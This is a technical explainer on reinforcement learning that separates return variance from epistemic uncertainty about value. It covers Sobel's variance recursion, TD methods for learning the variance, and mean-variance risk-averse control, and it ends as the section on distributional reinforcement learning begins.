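# Return variance and epistemic uncertainty about value: two Bellman recursions and what each can tell an agent

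## Two variances: how much outcomes vary and how well their average is known

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. Each action brings a numerical reward and leads to a new situation, and the agent's goal is a high total reward over time. Most algorithms therefore predict that total. The prediction can be uncertain because the total varies by chance from run to run, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. It can also be uncertain because the agent has seen too little to know the average total, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse because either can be expressed as a variance, in the same units.

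Suppose an agent can play either of two gambles. The first is a coin that the agent knows is fair, which pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails. The second is an untried machine that pays the same amount at every pull, and the agent gives probability ½ to that amount being 100 and ½ to its being 0. The agent's prediction for the next play is the same for both gambles, with mean ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 and variance ½ × (100 − 50)² + ½ × (0 − 50)² = 2,500. The coin's variance is all luck, since the agent already knows that the average payout is 50. The machine's variance comes entirely from the agent not knowing which amount the machine pays.

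### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

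Suppose the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in that one run:

$$G(s) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Two runs from the same state usually give different returns, because transitions, rewards and the policy's choices can all be random. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) studies deterministic environments, where the policy's random choices alone produce the distribution of returns. The return variance is the variance of *G*(*s*) in one given environment.

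The value *V*(*s*) is the mean of *G*(*s*). In any one environment, under a fixed policy, it is a single number, however wildly the returns behind it scatter. The return from *s* equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s')$$

Here *P*(*s′*|*s*) is the chance of moving from *s* to *s′* under the policy. If a step gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the next state has value 50 or 100 with equal chance, the current state's value is 10 + 0.9 × 75 = 77.5. An algorithm can compute long-run averages this way from one-step quantities, without working through every possible future.

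Each gamble is a Markov decision process with one state, one action and one payout. The coin has value 50 and return variance 2,500. The machine has value 100 or 0, and its return variance is 0 in either case.

### A posterior over environments

An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities. A Bayesian agent therefore keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, called the prior before it has data and the posterior afterward. Each environment gives a state a value, so the distribution over environments implies a distribution over the state's values. The variance of these values is the value uncertainty. For the coin, the posterior puts all its probability on one environment, so the value uncertainty is 0. For the machine, the posterior gives equal probability to an environment where the value is 100 and one where it is 0, so the value uncertainty is 2,500.

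The posterior-mean model, a single environment whose transition probabilities are the posterior averages, loses information that the whole posterior contains. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that this averaged model can be random even if every environment in the posterior is deterministic. For the machine, averaging "always 100" with "always 0" gives an environment that pays 100 half the time, just as the coin does. The return variance computed inside that model is 2,500, even though the machine's payout cannot vary.

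### The law of total variance

The two variances add up. Write *D* for the agent's data and *M* for a candidate environment with value *V*<sub>M</sub>. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(G \mid D)}_{\text{total predictive variance}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid M)\big]}_{\text{posterior average of return variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{M}(V_M)}_{\text{value uncertainty}}$$

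where the outer average and the outer variance run over the posterior. The proof takes three steps. Inside one environment, the mean of *G*² is Var(*G*|*M*) + *V*<sub>M</sub>². Averaging over the posterior gives the average return variance plus the average of *V*<sub>M</sub>². Subtracting the square of the overall mean turns the left side into the total variance, and turns the average of *V*<sub>M</sub>² into the variance of *V*<sub>M</sub>. For the coin the law reads 2,500 = 2,500 + 0. For the machine it reads 2,500 = 0 + 2,500.

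This is only algebra, so it holds for any weighted collection of models. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) applies it to an ensemble, a group of value estimates for the same task, and explicitly does not claim a Bayesian posterior for the result. The last term measures ignorance only to the extent that the weights reflect what the agent has reason to believe.

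Uncertainty can also be measured by quantities other than variance. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive the measure from the decision the agent faces. The measure is variance if the agent must give a number and is scored by squared error, and entropy if it must give a distribution and is scored by logarithmic loss. They also object, with some justification, that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each now used for several different quantities. "Return variance" and "value uncertainty" are narrower terms, so they are less likely to be misread.

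### What data can and cannot remove

Pulling the machine once reveals its payout, which reduces the value uncertainty from 2,500 to 0. The coin's return variance stays at 2,500 after any number of flips, because it is a property of the coin and doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. For example, a bent coin pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent starts out believing every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. If *n* flips come up heads exactly half the time, the posterior for the chance of heads has mean ½ and variance 1 / (4(*n* + 3)). The value uncertainty is 10,000 times that, or 2,500 / (*n* + 3). The total predictive variance stays at 2,500 because the next flip is still even odds, and the average return variance is this total minus the value uncertainty.

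| Flips seen | Value uncertainty | Posterior average of return variance | Total predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 833 | 1,667 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 192 | 2,308 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 24 | 2,476 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,498 | 2,500 |

The value uncertainty is roughly proportional to one over the number of flips. *EUBRL* (2025) proves an upper bound of the same order for transitions with many possible outcomes, assuming a Dirichlet prior, the usual choice for unknown probabilities.

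For the bent coin, the third column of the table shows the agent's average guess at the return variance, which changes with data even though the actual return variance is fixed. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the corresponding term in the entropy version is only an estimate of the irreducible part and can be far off when data are scarce. The same is true for variance. If the bent coin had two heads, its return variance would be 0, but an agent with no data would still estimate it at 1,667.

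Value uncertainty shrinks with data only on average, which is how Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) state it in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*. By the law of total variance, the value uncertainty an agent can expect to have after its next observation equals its present value uncertainty minus the variance of the updated mean, and a variance is never negative. A particular observation can still increase it. An agent that is 90% sure the machine pays 100 has value uncertainty 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 900. A rumour that lowers its confidence to 50% raises the figure to 2,500.

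To reduce epistemic uncertainty, the data must also be informative about the unknown quantity. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case where all the training data come from one region, in which labels are fair coin flips, but the labels to be predicted are in another region, where a hidden bit determines them. No amount of training data reduces the uncertainty about that bit, but one observation from the other region removes it. In terms of the gambles, the agent learns nothing about the machine by flipping the coin, however many times it does so. This matters for any agent that learns from a fixed record of somebody else's behaviour, because the record may not include the states the agent knows least about.

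Return variance and uncertainty about value are separate quantities, but noisier returns make that uncertainty slower to remove. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* with two distributions that have equal means but different spreads. If we are equally unsure of both means, an extra sample is more useful from the distribution with the smaller spread, because we learn more about the mean from a less noisy observation.

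What counts as chance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss that becomes predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not. In a Markov decision process, the choice of states determines what counts as chance. Return variance is irreducible for an agent that sees the world through those states, but a richer description might make part of it learnable.

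### Why one prediction cannot separate them

In every row of the table, the forecast for the next flip is 100 or 0 at even odds. The forecast is the same for the untouched machine and the fair coin. An agent that keeps only this forecast cannot calculate from it whether it has made a thousand observations or none.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each label probability 0.5. People may be split on the drawing, or they may all agree and the network may have had too little data to learn which label they choose. Predicting two labels together distinguishes these cases. The first label leaves the probabilities for the second at 0.5 if people are split, but determines the second if they all agree.

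The gambles follow the same pattern. Over two plays, the coin gives each of the four possible sequences probability ¼, while the machine pays 100 both times with probability ½ and 0 both times with probability ½. Over 100 plays, the coin's average payout has variance 2,500 / 100 = 25 and standard deviation 5, while the machine's average still has variance 2,500 and standard deviation 50. Repetition averages out luck, but it reduces the agent's ignorance only if the agent looks at the results and learns from them.

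Osband and colleagues also prove that a network can score well on single predictions and still lead to actions no better than random guessing. A network that scores well enough on joint predictions leads to near-optimal actions.

### Internal and parametric variance

The distinction predates deep reinforcement learning, and it was published more than a decade before Moerland and colleagues (2017), who believed they were the first to draw it. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (2007), Mannor, Simester and colleagues separate "internal" variance, which reflects the randomness of transitions and rewards, from "parametric" variance, which arises when the transition probabilities and expected rewards are estimates. They describe an experiment for each. Internal variance is seen in the spread of total rewards when one fixed model is run many times from the same state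 under the same policy. Parametric variance is seen in the differences between average total rewards when several estimates of the model are each run many times. The same four researchers had given formulas defining both variances in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004).

Internal variance is return variance. Parametric variance corresponds less directly to value uncertainty. In the main text of the 2007 paper, which uses classical statistics, parametric variance is the spread of the estimated value across data sets drawn from one fixed environment. Value uncertainty is the spread of the value across possible environments, given one fixed data set. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) work out this Bayesian version in the paper's *Electronic Companion*, with Dirichlet priors on the transitions and normal priors on the rewards, and find nearly the same expressions unless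 the prior is informative. In both versions, the variance goes to zero as the counts grow, and the standard deviation falls like one over the square root of the smallest state-action count.

Their example comes from a mail-order catalog firm with 1.72 million customers. Each of the 64 states is a coarse summary of a customer's past purchases, and the action is to mail a catalog or not. Mannor and colleagues split the records into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, estimated a model from each part, and computed the value of the firm's existing policy under each model. The full data gave an average value of $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates had a standard deviation of $0.97, and 95% of them lay between $26.59 and $30.49, a wide range for so many observations. The spread shrank slowly with more data. In the 2004 version of the study, the standard deviation fell from 6.4% of the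 value to 2.9% as the parts grew from 0.66 million to 16.26 million transactions. Under the square-root rule, it would have fallen to about a fifth of its starting level.

The firm had good reason to care about this variance and ignore the other. It mails to many customers, so luck in any one customer's purchases averages out, while an error in the estimated model affects the forecast for all of them. But Mannor and colleagues note that internal variance matters in its own right to an investor holding a single portfolio. To calculate it, they refer to an expression Sobel published in 1982.

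## The Bellman equation for the variance of the return

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, showed that return variance obeys an equation of the same form as the Bellman equation for the value, so an algorithm can also compute it from one-step quantities. Sobel cites closely related earlier work: a 1960 formula by Kemeny and Snell for the second moment of the time a Markov chain takes to reach a given state, and 1978 lecture notes by Platzman on the second moment of total undiscounted reward.

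### Deriving the recursion

An agent in state *s* collects a reward *r*, moves to *s′*, and then collects the return from *s′*, so *G*(*s*) = *r* + γ*G*(*s′*). Subtracting the value *V*(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γ*V*(*s′*) on the right, gives

$$G(s) - V(s) = \underbrace{\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]}_{\delta} + \gamma\,\big[G(s') - V(s')\big]$$

The first bracket, δ, is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It measures how much better or worse this step went than the agent should have expected. If the values are correct, its average is zero by the Bellman equation. The second bracket measures how much better or worse all the later steps went, taken together, than the agent should have expected.

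The return variance σ²(*s*) is the average of the square of the left side. Squaring the right side produces three terms:

$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] + 2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(G(s') - V(s'))\big] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(G(s') - V(s'))^2\big]$$

The middle term is zero. Once the reward and the next state are fixed, δ is a fixed number, and *G*(*s′*) − *V*(*s′*) averages to zero because, under the Markov assumption, *V*(*s′*) is the average return from *s′* whatever came before. The last term is γ² times the average return variance at the next state. Since δ has mean zero, E[δ²] is the variance of *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), and the result is Sobel's recursion:

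$$\sigma^2(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma V(s') \mid s\big)}_{\text{source term}} + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\sigma^2(s')$$

The discount appears squared because variance is in squared units. Multiplying a random amount by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

Sobel's proof expands the second moment of the return. He credits Daniel Heyman with observing that the law of total variance gives another proof. The previous section used the same law to separate chance from ignorance, but this proof conditions on the next state instead of the unknown environment.

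In the earlier example, a step gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the next state has value 50 or 100 with equal chance. The current value is 77.5, so the TD error is −22.5 or +22.5 and the source term is 22.5² = 506.25. If the returns from the two next states have variances 0 and 400, the second part of the recursion adds γ² times their mean, 0.81 × 200 = 162, and the return variance is 668.25.

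Sobel gives an example in which each state's reward is fixed, so all of the return variance comes from the random timing of a move between states. The discount is 0.5, and the agent starts in a waiting state with reward 0. At each step it stays there with probability 0.8, and otherwise it moves permanently to a state with reward 10 per step and value 20. The waiting state has value 10/3. Its source term is 0.25 × [0.2 × 20² + 0.8 × (10/3)²] − (10/3)² = 11.11. Its return variance satisfies σ² = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8 × σ², so σ² = 13.89.

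Repeatedly substituting the recursion into itself shows that the return variance is the expected sum of the source terms along the agent's path, with the term *t* steps ahead weighted by γ²ᵗ. *UCB Momentum Q-learning* (2021) has a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. In that version, the variance of the total reward is the sum of the one-step variances over all steps, states and actions, each weighted by the probability that the agent reaches that state and action at that step.

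### Unit noise at every step

Suppose every reward contains independent noise of variance 1 and nothing else is random. The return variance is then the same everywhere and satisfies σ² = 1 + γ²σ², so

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The factor 1 / (1 − γ²) is 5.26 at γ = 0.9 and 50.3 at γ = 0.99. Using γ instead of γ² would give 10 and 100, almost twice the correct values.

The recursion requires the reward noise to be independent at each step. If the environment instead draws the noise once and adds the same draw to every reward, the draw shifts the return by 1/(1 − γ) times its value, and at γ = 0.9 the return's variance is 10² = 100. An agent whose states leave out the draw would still calculate 5.26, because each reward has variance 1. The process isn't Markov in those states, since an above-average reward now predicts above-average rewards later. The cross terms therefore don't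 vanish, and the recursion misses 95% of the variance.

### Learning the second moment

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, applying Sobel's formula means solving two systems of linear equations, one for the values and one for the variances. An agent in a large, unknown environment has to learn both from experience. The usual method for values is TD learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for *s* toward *r* plus γ times its estimate for *s′*. The change is the TD error multiplied by a small fraction called the step size. When there are too many states for a table, the estimate is often a weighted sum of features of the state, and the agent adjusts the weights.

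Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extended TD learning to return variance by an indirect route. The source term in Sobel's recursion contains squares of values, so the variance equation isn't linear in the unknowns, and standard TD theory relies on linear equations. They therefore learn the second moment *M*(*s*), the average of the squared return. In their setting the agent acts in episodes that end, there is no discount, and the reward depends only on the state. Squaring *r* + *G*(*s′*) and averaging gives the second of these equations:

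$$V(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')$$

$$M(s) = r(s)^2 + 2\,r(s)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s') + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,M(s')$$

Both equations are linear in *V* and *M* together. Tamar and colleagues write *J* for the value, so their variance is *M* − *J*². Discounting multiplies the middle term of the second equation by γ and the last term by γ². In Sobel's example, the waiting state has zero reward, so *M* = 0.25 × (0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × *M*), which gives *M* = 25. The variance is therefore 25 − (10/3)² = 13.89, as before.

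Two algorithms estimate the weights of *V* and *M*. The least-squares version simulates many episodes, averages products of features and rewards over them, and solves one linear system for the weights of *V* and then another for those of *M*. The incremental version, TD(0), adjusts both sets of weights after each episode, using the TD error for *V* and the corresponding error in the second equation for *M*.

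Tamar and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability 1, assuming that the policy eventually ends every episode, that the agent has some chance of visiting each state, and that no feature is redundant. TD(0) also needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The proof uses the fact that errors in *V* affect *M* but not the reverse. If the distance measure gives enough weight to the error in *V*, the joint update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions by at least a fixed factor. The algorithms converge to a solution that the features can express, whose distance from the true *V* and *M* is at most 1/(1 − β) times the smallest distance the features allow, where β is the contraction factor.

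They tested the least-squares method in a simulated pinball maze, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target while random noise disturbs its velocity. Each step gives a reward of −1. From 3,000 episodes, the method produced a map of the standard deviation of the return over the whole maze. For comparison, they ran 500 episodes from each of 2,500 points, 1,250,000 in total, and took the sample variance at each point. They show the two maps side by side but give no error figure, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using less data. The map contains information that the values lack. The value falls roughly in line with distance from the target, but one area before the first turn has a higher standard deviation than the farthest point of the maze. A later journal version, *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*, also reports needing much less data than standard simulation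 for an option-pricing problem.

These convergence proofs don't give a rate. Sangadi, L.A. and Jagannathan (2024) give one for discounted tasks in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, and say no earlier work had done so. If the algorithm averages its later estimates, the mean squared error falls in proportion to one over the number of updates. The product of reward and next value in the equation for *M* ties the estimate of *M* to the estimate of value, so a safe constant step size depends on properties of the environment and features that the agent usually doesn't know. Sangadi and colleagues remove this dependence by adding regularization, a penalty on large weights.

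### Negative variances

The variance estimate *M̂* − *V̂*² can be negative, even though a true variance never is, because the algorithm approximates *M* and *V* separately and does not require *M̂* to be at least *V̂*². The subtraction also magnifies small errors. If the value *V* is 100 and the return variance is 25, the second moment *M* is 10,025. If *M̂* is exactly right but *V̂* is 1% too high, the estimated variance is 10,025 − 10,201 = −176.

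More data doesn't always prevent negative variance estimates. Tamar and colleagues show this on a chain of 30 states, each with reward −1, where the agent moves forward with probability 0.7 and backward otherwise. They approximate the value by a straight line and the second moment by a quadratic, and solve the equations exactly, so there is no sampling error. The resulting variance is still negative in the last two states.

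To fix this, they estimate *V* first and then fit *M* subject to *M̂*(*s*) ≥ *V̂*(*s*)² at a chosen set of states. Because *V̂* is already fixed, each constraint is linear in the weights of *M*, and they give an iterative algorithm that converges to the constrained solution. In the chain, this makes the estimated variance positive at every state. In general, it guarantees a nonnegative estimate only at the chosen states.

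In *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning*, White and White (2016) use a cruder remedy, replacing any negative variance estimate with zero. This suits their purpose, but it would be a bad choice for an agent that treats zero variance as a sign of safety, because a zero can also mean that the estimate has failed.

### Learning the variance directly

The derivation of Sobel's recursion suggests a simpler method. The source term is the average squared TD error, so the return variance is formally the value function of another task, in which the reward is δ² and the discount is γ². An agent that already runs one TD learner for the value can run a second one for the variance. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, propose this "direct" method. For the ordinary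 return, its update is

$$\hat\sigma^2(s) \leftarrow \hat\sigma^2(s) + \bar\alpha\,\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\,\hat\sigma^2(s') - \hat\sigma^2(s)\big]$$

where ᾱ is the step size of the variance learner. In a table, if the estimates start at zero or above and ᾱ is at most 1, they can never become negative, because each update averages numbers that aren't negative.

Sobel's formula is already an equation for the variance, although Sherstan and colleagues credit Sobel with the equation for the second moment and call theirs the first general Bellman operator for the variance itself. They add a way to learn the variance from samples, and they extend the equation to discounts that depend on the state, to data from a different policy, and to λ-returns. A λ-return is a target for value learning that blends the observed rewards with the agent's own value estimates. At λ = 1 it is the ordinary return,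 and at smaller λ it relies more on the estimates and varies less. For λ-returns, the discount in the variance recursion becomes γ²λ². Over four undiscounted steps with unit reward noise, the variance of the return is 4, but at λ = 0.9 the variance of the λ-return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 = 3.0. The lower figure measures the noise in the agent's learning target and understates the spread of actual outcomes.

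The comparison method in their experiments is VTD, the second-moment algorithm of White and White, which also handles λ-returns. White and White wanted the variance so they could set λ separately for each state. Their rule sets λ to *e*² / (σ² + *e*²), where *e* is the error in the value estimate and σ² is the variance of the return, both at the next state. This gives more weight to observed rewards where the value estimate is poor, and to the value estimate where returns are noisy. The rule only works if the algorithm separates error from noise, and White and White explicitly distinguish their problem from earlier work on the variance of the value function.

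For the main comparison, Sherstan and colleagues used a chain of four states with a reward of mean 1 and variance 1 at each step, and λ = 0.9. With equal step sizes for the value and variance learners, the two methods behaved alike. When the value learner's step size was ten times larger, the direct estimate rose smoothly to the right level, while the VTD estimate first fell well below zero, because *V̂*² grew faster than *M̂*. When the variance learner's step size was ten times larger, both overshot and VTD overshot more. Even with the value estimate fixed at the truth, VTD was noisier. Their measurements of the average change in the variance estimates per episode show the size of the gap:

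| Setting | VTD | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Equal step sizes | 0.00415 | 0.00415 |
| Value step size ten times larger | 0.143 | 0.00387 |
| Variance step size ten times larger | 0.142 | 0.0419 |
| Values fixed at the truth | 0.0166 | 0.00381 |
| Step sizes set automatically for each learner | 0.0752 | 0.00884 |

The gap arises because a surprising reward changes *M̂* and *V̂*² by similar amounts, each roughly proportional to the value, and these changes cancel in the subtraction only if the two learners move at the same speed. The direct method never adds the squared value, so it doesn't depend on this cancellation. Sherstan and colleagues expect a wider gap where returns are large, as in a helicopter simulation with a penalty of a million for crashing, but they didn't test this. Their experiments favour the direct method, though they cover only the chain and one other small problem,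 both with a separate table entry for each state.

Learning from another policy's behaviour introduces a further variance that is easy to mistake for return variance. The standard correction multiplies each step's contribution by ρ, the probability of the action under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that acted. For the corrected return, the factor γ² in the recursion becomes γ²ρ². Suppose that at every step the acting policy has a one-in-ten chance of taking the action that the policy of interest always takes. Then ρ² averages 0.1 × 10² = 10, the factor at γ = 0.9 averages 8.1, and the variance is infinite. White and White warn about such cases. Only the corrected estimate has this infinite variance, and the return under either policy may hardly vary. Sherstan and colleagues give separate settings of their algorithm for the two variances.

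### When the value estimate is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the TD error uses the true values. A learning agent has only estimates. If the estimate at *s* is off by *e*(*s*), the TD error that the agent observes is

$$\hat\delta = \delta + \gamma\,e(s') - e(s)$$

and its square mixes chance with the agent's own mistakes. Suppose a single state pays exactly 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9. Its value is 10 and its return variance is 0. If the agent's estimate is 20, every TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −1, and its square is 1. With the value estimate held fixed, the direct method settles at 1 / 0.19 = 5.26. That is exactly what it would learn for a state with unit reward noise and a perfectly known value.

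The TD errors average to zero under reward noise but are −1 every time with the wrong estimate. Squaring them discards the sign, so the variance learner can't distinguish the two cases.

The figure of 5.26 is no use as a measure of ignorance either, because the value estimate is off by 10, which is a squared error of 100. Most of this error cancels in the TD error because it is nearly the same before and after the step. If the errors at successive states were +10 or −10 at random, independently of each other and of the rewards, they would add 100 + 81 = 181 to the squared TD error per step on average. The amount that value errors add to the variance estimate therefore depends on how they differ from one state to the next, as well as on their size.

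Wrong value estimates can also keep the squared TD error from reflecting randomness in the next state. In the earlier example, the step gives a reward of 10 and leads to a state worth 50 or 100. If the agent has just begun and estimates every value as 0, its TD error is 10 whichever state comes next. The squared error is then 100, while the true source term is 506.25. The TD error can't reflect the difference between the two states until the agent has learned that one is worth more.

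Sherstan and colleagues prove that if the squared value error and a covariance between the TD error and the next state's value error are both at most ε, the variance recursion is off by at most 3ε at each step. These errors accumulate along the path. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the total can be as large as 3ε / 0.19, or about 16ε, so the bound is small only when the values are already accurate.

They also measured the effect by adding fixed random errors to the true values in their second test problem and running both variance learners for 80,000 steps. The direct method's average estimates drifted upward. VTD's average estimates stayed closer to the truth and fell where they moved at all, but its individual estimates were so much noisier that its total squared error was larger. The one-state example shows how these opposite biases arise. With the value estimate fixed at 20, the second-moment method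 gives *M̂* = (1 + 2 × 0.9 × 20) / 0.19 = 194.7 and a variance of 194.7 − 400 = −205. With the estimate fixed at 0, which is equally far from the true value, it gives a variance of +5.26. These two variances average −100, the negative of the squared value error, while the direct method gives +5.26 in both cases.

The contamination is worst early in learning. It fades as the value errors shrink if the agent uses a table and keeps visiting every state, and it persists if the features can't represent the true values. But small TD errors don't show that the agent knows the value. Suppose it flips the bent coin from the previous section once, gets heads, and fits its value estimate exactly to that result. The estimate is 100, and both the TD error on the data and the variance that the direct method learns from it are 0. Under the uniform prior, the value uncertainty after one flip is still 10,000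 / 18, or about 556.

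## Uses of return variance: risk-averse control and distributional reinforcement learning

An agent that can estimate return variance can use it to avoid risk. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a fund manager who rebalances during the year and cares about both the mean and the variance of the year's return. Another of their examples is a factory process that should deposit as much material as possible on each component while keeping the components alike. The agent can subtract a penalty proportional to the variance, or it can put a limit on the variance:

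$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[G] - c\,\mathrm{Var}(G) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[G] \text{ subject to } \mathrm{Var}(G) \le v$$

Here *G* is the return from the start state, and *c* sets how much mean return the agent will give up to reduce the variance by one unit. Tamar and colleagues list some variants, such as minimizing the variance subject to a minimum mean, or maximizing the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. All of these criteria deal with randomness in the return, so an agent that knew its environment perfectly would still have a reason to use them.

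### A plan that the agent abandons

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest mean return by working backward, picking the best action in the last states, then in the states before them, and so on. This works because a higher value in a later state can never lower the value of an earlier one, but variance doesn't have this property.

Suppose a fair coin leads either to a sure return of 10 or to a choice between a sure return of 4 and a gamble that gives 7 or 13 with equal chance. The agent maximizes the mean minus the variance, so *c* = 1.

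| When the agent evaluates | Option | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin | Gamble | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Before the coin | Sure 4 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| At the choice | Gamble | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| At the choice | Sure 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Before the coin toss, the agent should plan to gamble, but if it reaches the choice and applies the same criterion again, it takes the sure 4. By the law of total variance, the variance before the toss is the average variance remaining after it plus the variance between the means of the two branches. The gamble has the same mean as the other branch, so planning to gamble gives a variance of ½ × 9 = 4.5. The sure 4 has no variance of its own, but planning to take it makes the branch means 10 and 4, which gives a variance of 9. After the toss, the difference between branches no longer counts, so the agent compares a variance of 9 for the gamble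 with 0 for the sure 4.

An agent that plans backward chooses the policy that scores −2, measured from the start. To get 5.5, it has to commit to the gamble in advance. Sobel's recursion gives the right variance for either policy, so better variance estimates wouldn't help. An agent that maximizes the expected utility of its total reward doesn't have this problem. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis note, it can add the running total to the state and then use ordinary dynamic programming.

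Variance criteria can also make an agent turn down reward. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy chooses 1 only when the first reward was 0, so that the total is always 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker who has received unexpectedly large rewards may even seek out losses.

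### Hardness results

The same example shows that the agent needs memory. A policy that depends only on the current state and time can't compensate for the first payment, and the best it can do with zero variance is to collect nothing. For ordinary reward maximization, the current state and time are always enough.

Randomizing can help too. Suppose one action has mean 0 and variance 0, another has mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed ½. A policy that doesn't randomize must take the first action. A policy that takes the second action with probability *p* has mean *p* and variance 2*p* − *p*², so *p* can be as high as 0.29. With a penalty on variance instead of a limit, randomizing never helps, because a mixture of policies can't score higher than the best policy in it.

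Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Given a list, they build a task that half of the time ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to add the number to the total or subtract it. The variance is zero only if this branch also totals 0, which requires an equal split. A fast test for a zero-variance policy would therefore also be a fast test for an equal split.

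Large rewards cause some of the difficulty. If the rewards are whole numbers, an agent can add the running total to its state. With 100 states, 50 steps and rewards between −10 and 10, there are at most 100 × 1,001 = 100,100 combinations of state and total. The mean and second moment of the return are linear in the probabilities of visiting these combinations, so linear programming applies. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance, in time that grows with the size of the largest reward. For policies that see only the state and the time, they prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if all the numbers are small.

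*Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that Sobel gave no optimization algorithm with his 1982 formula. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that efficient methods were still missing for total reward over a fixed number of steps, and proposes an algorithm. If P ≠ NP, as is generally conjectured, no algorithm can be both exact and fast on every such problem.

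### Improving a policy by gradient steps

Policy-gradient methods settle for less than the best policy. The agent's action probabilities depend on adjustable parameters, and the agent repeatedly changes these in the direction that raises its score. Changing the policy changes the variance E[(*G* − *J*)²] in two ways, through the probabilities of the returns and through their mean *J*. A small change in *J* has no first-order effect, because *G* − *J* averages to zero. The gradient is therefore the same as in an ordinary task where each run earns

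$$G - c\,(G - J)^2$$

with *J* held at its current value. The agent updates *J* as the policy changes. The actor-critic algorithm that Sangadi and colleagues analyse belongs to this family, with learned estimates of the value and the second moment guiding the changes to the policy.

In the coin example, an agent that gambles with probability *p* has a score from the start of −2 − 1.5*p* + 9*p*², which falls until *p* = 1/12 and then rises. Gradient steps that begin below 1/12 therefore lead to the sure 4 and a score of −2, while steps that begin above it lead to always gambling and a score of 5.5. When the agent never gambles, *J* is 7, and the sure 4 earns 4 − 9 = −5 against an average of −8 for the gamble. When it always gambles, *J* is 10, and the sure 4 earns 4 − 36 = −32 against 1. Under each policy the other option is worse, so gradient steps can get stuck. But the method evaluates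 every choice from the start state, unlike backward planning.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the whole distribution of the return, an approach now called distributional reinforcement learning. It starts from the same identity as Sobel's derivation:

$$G(s) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\,G(s')$$

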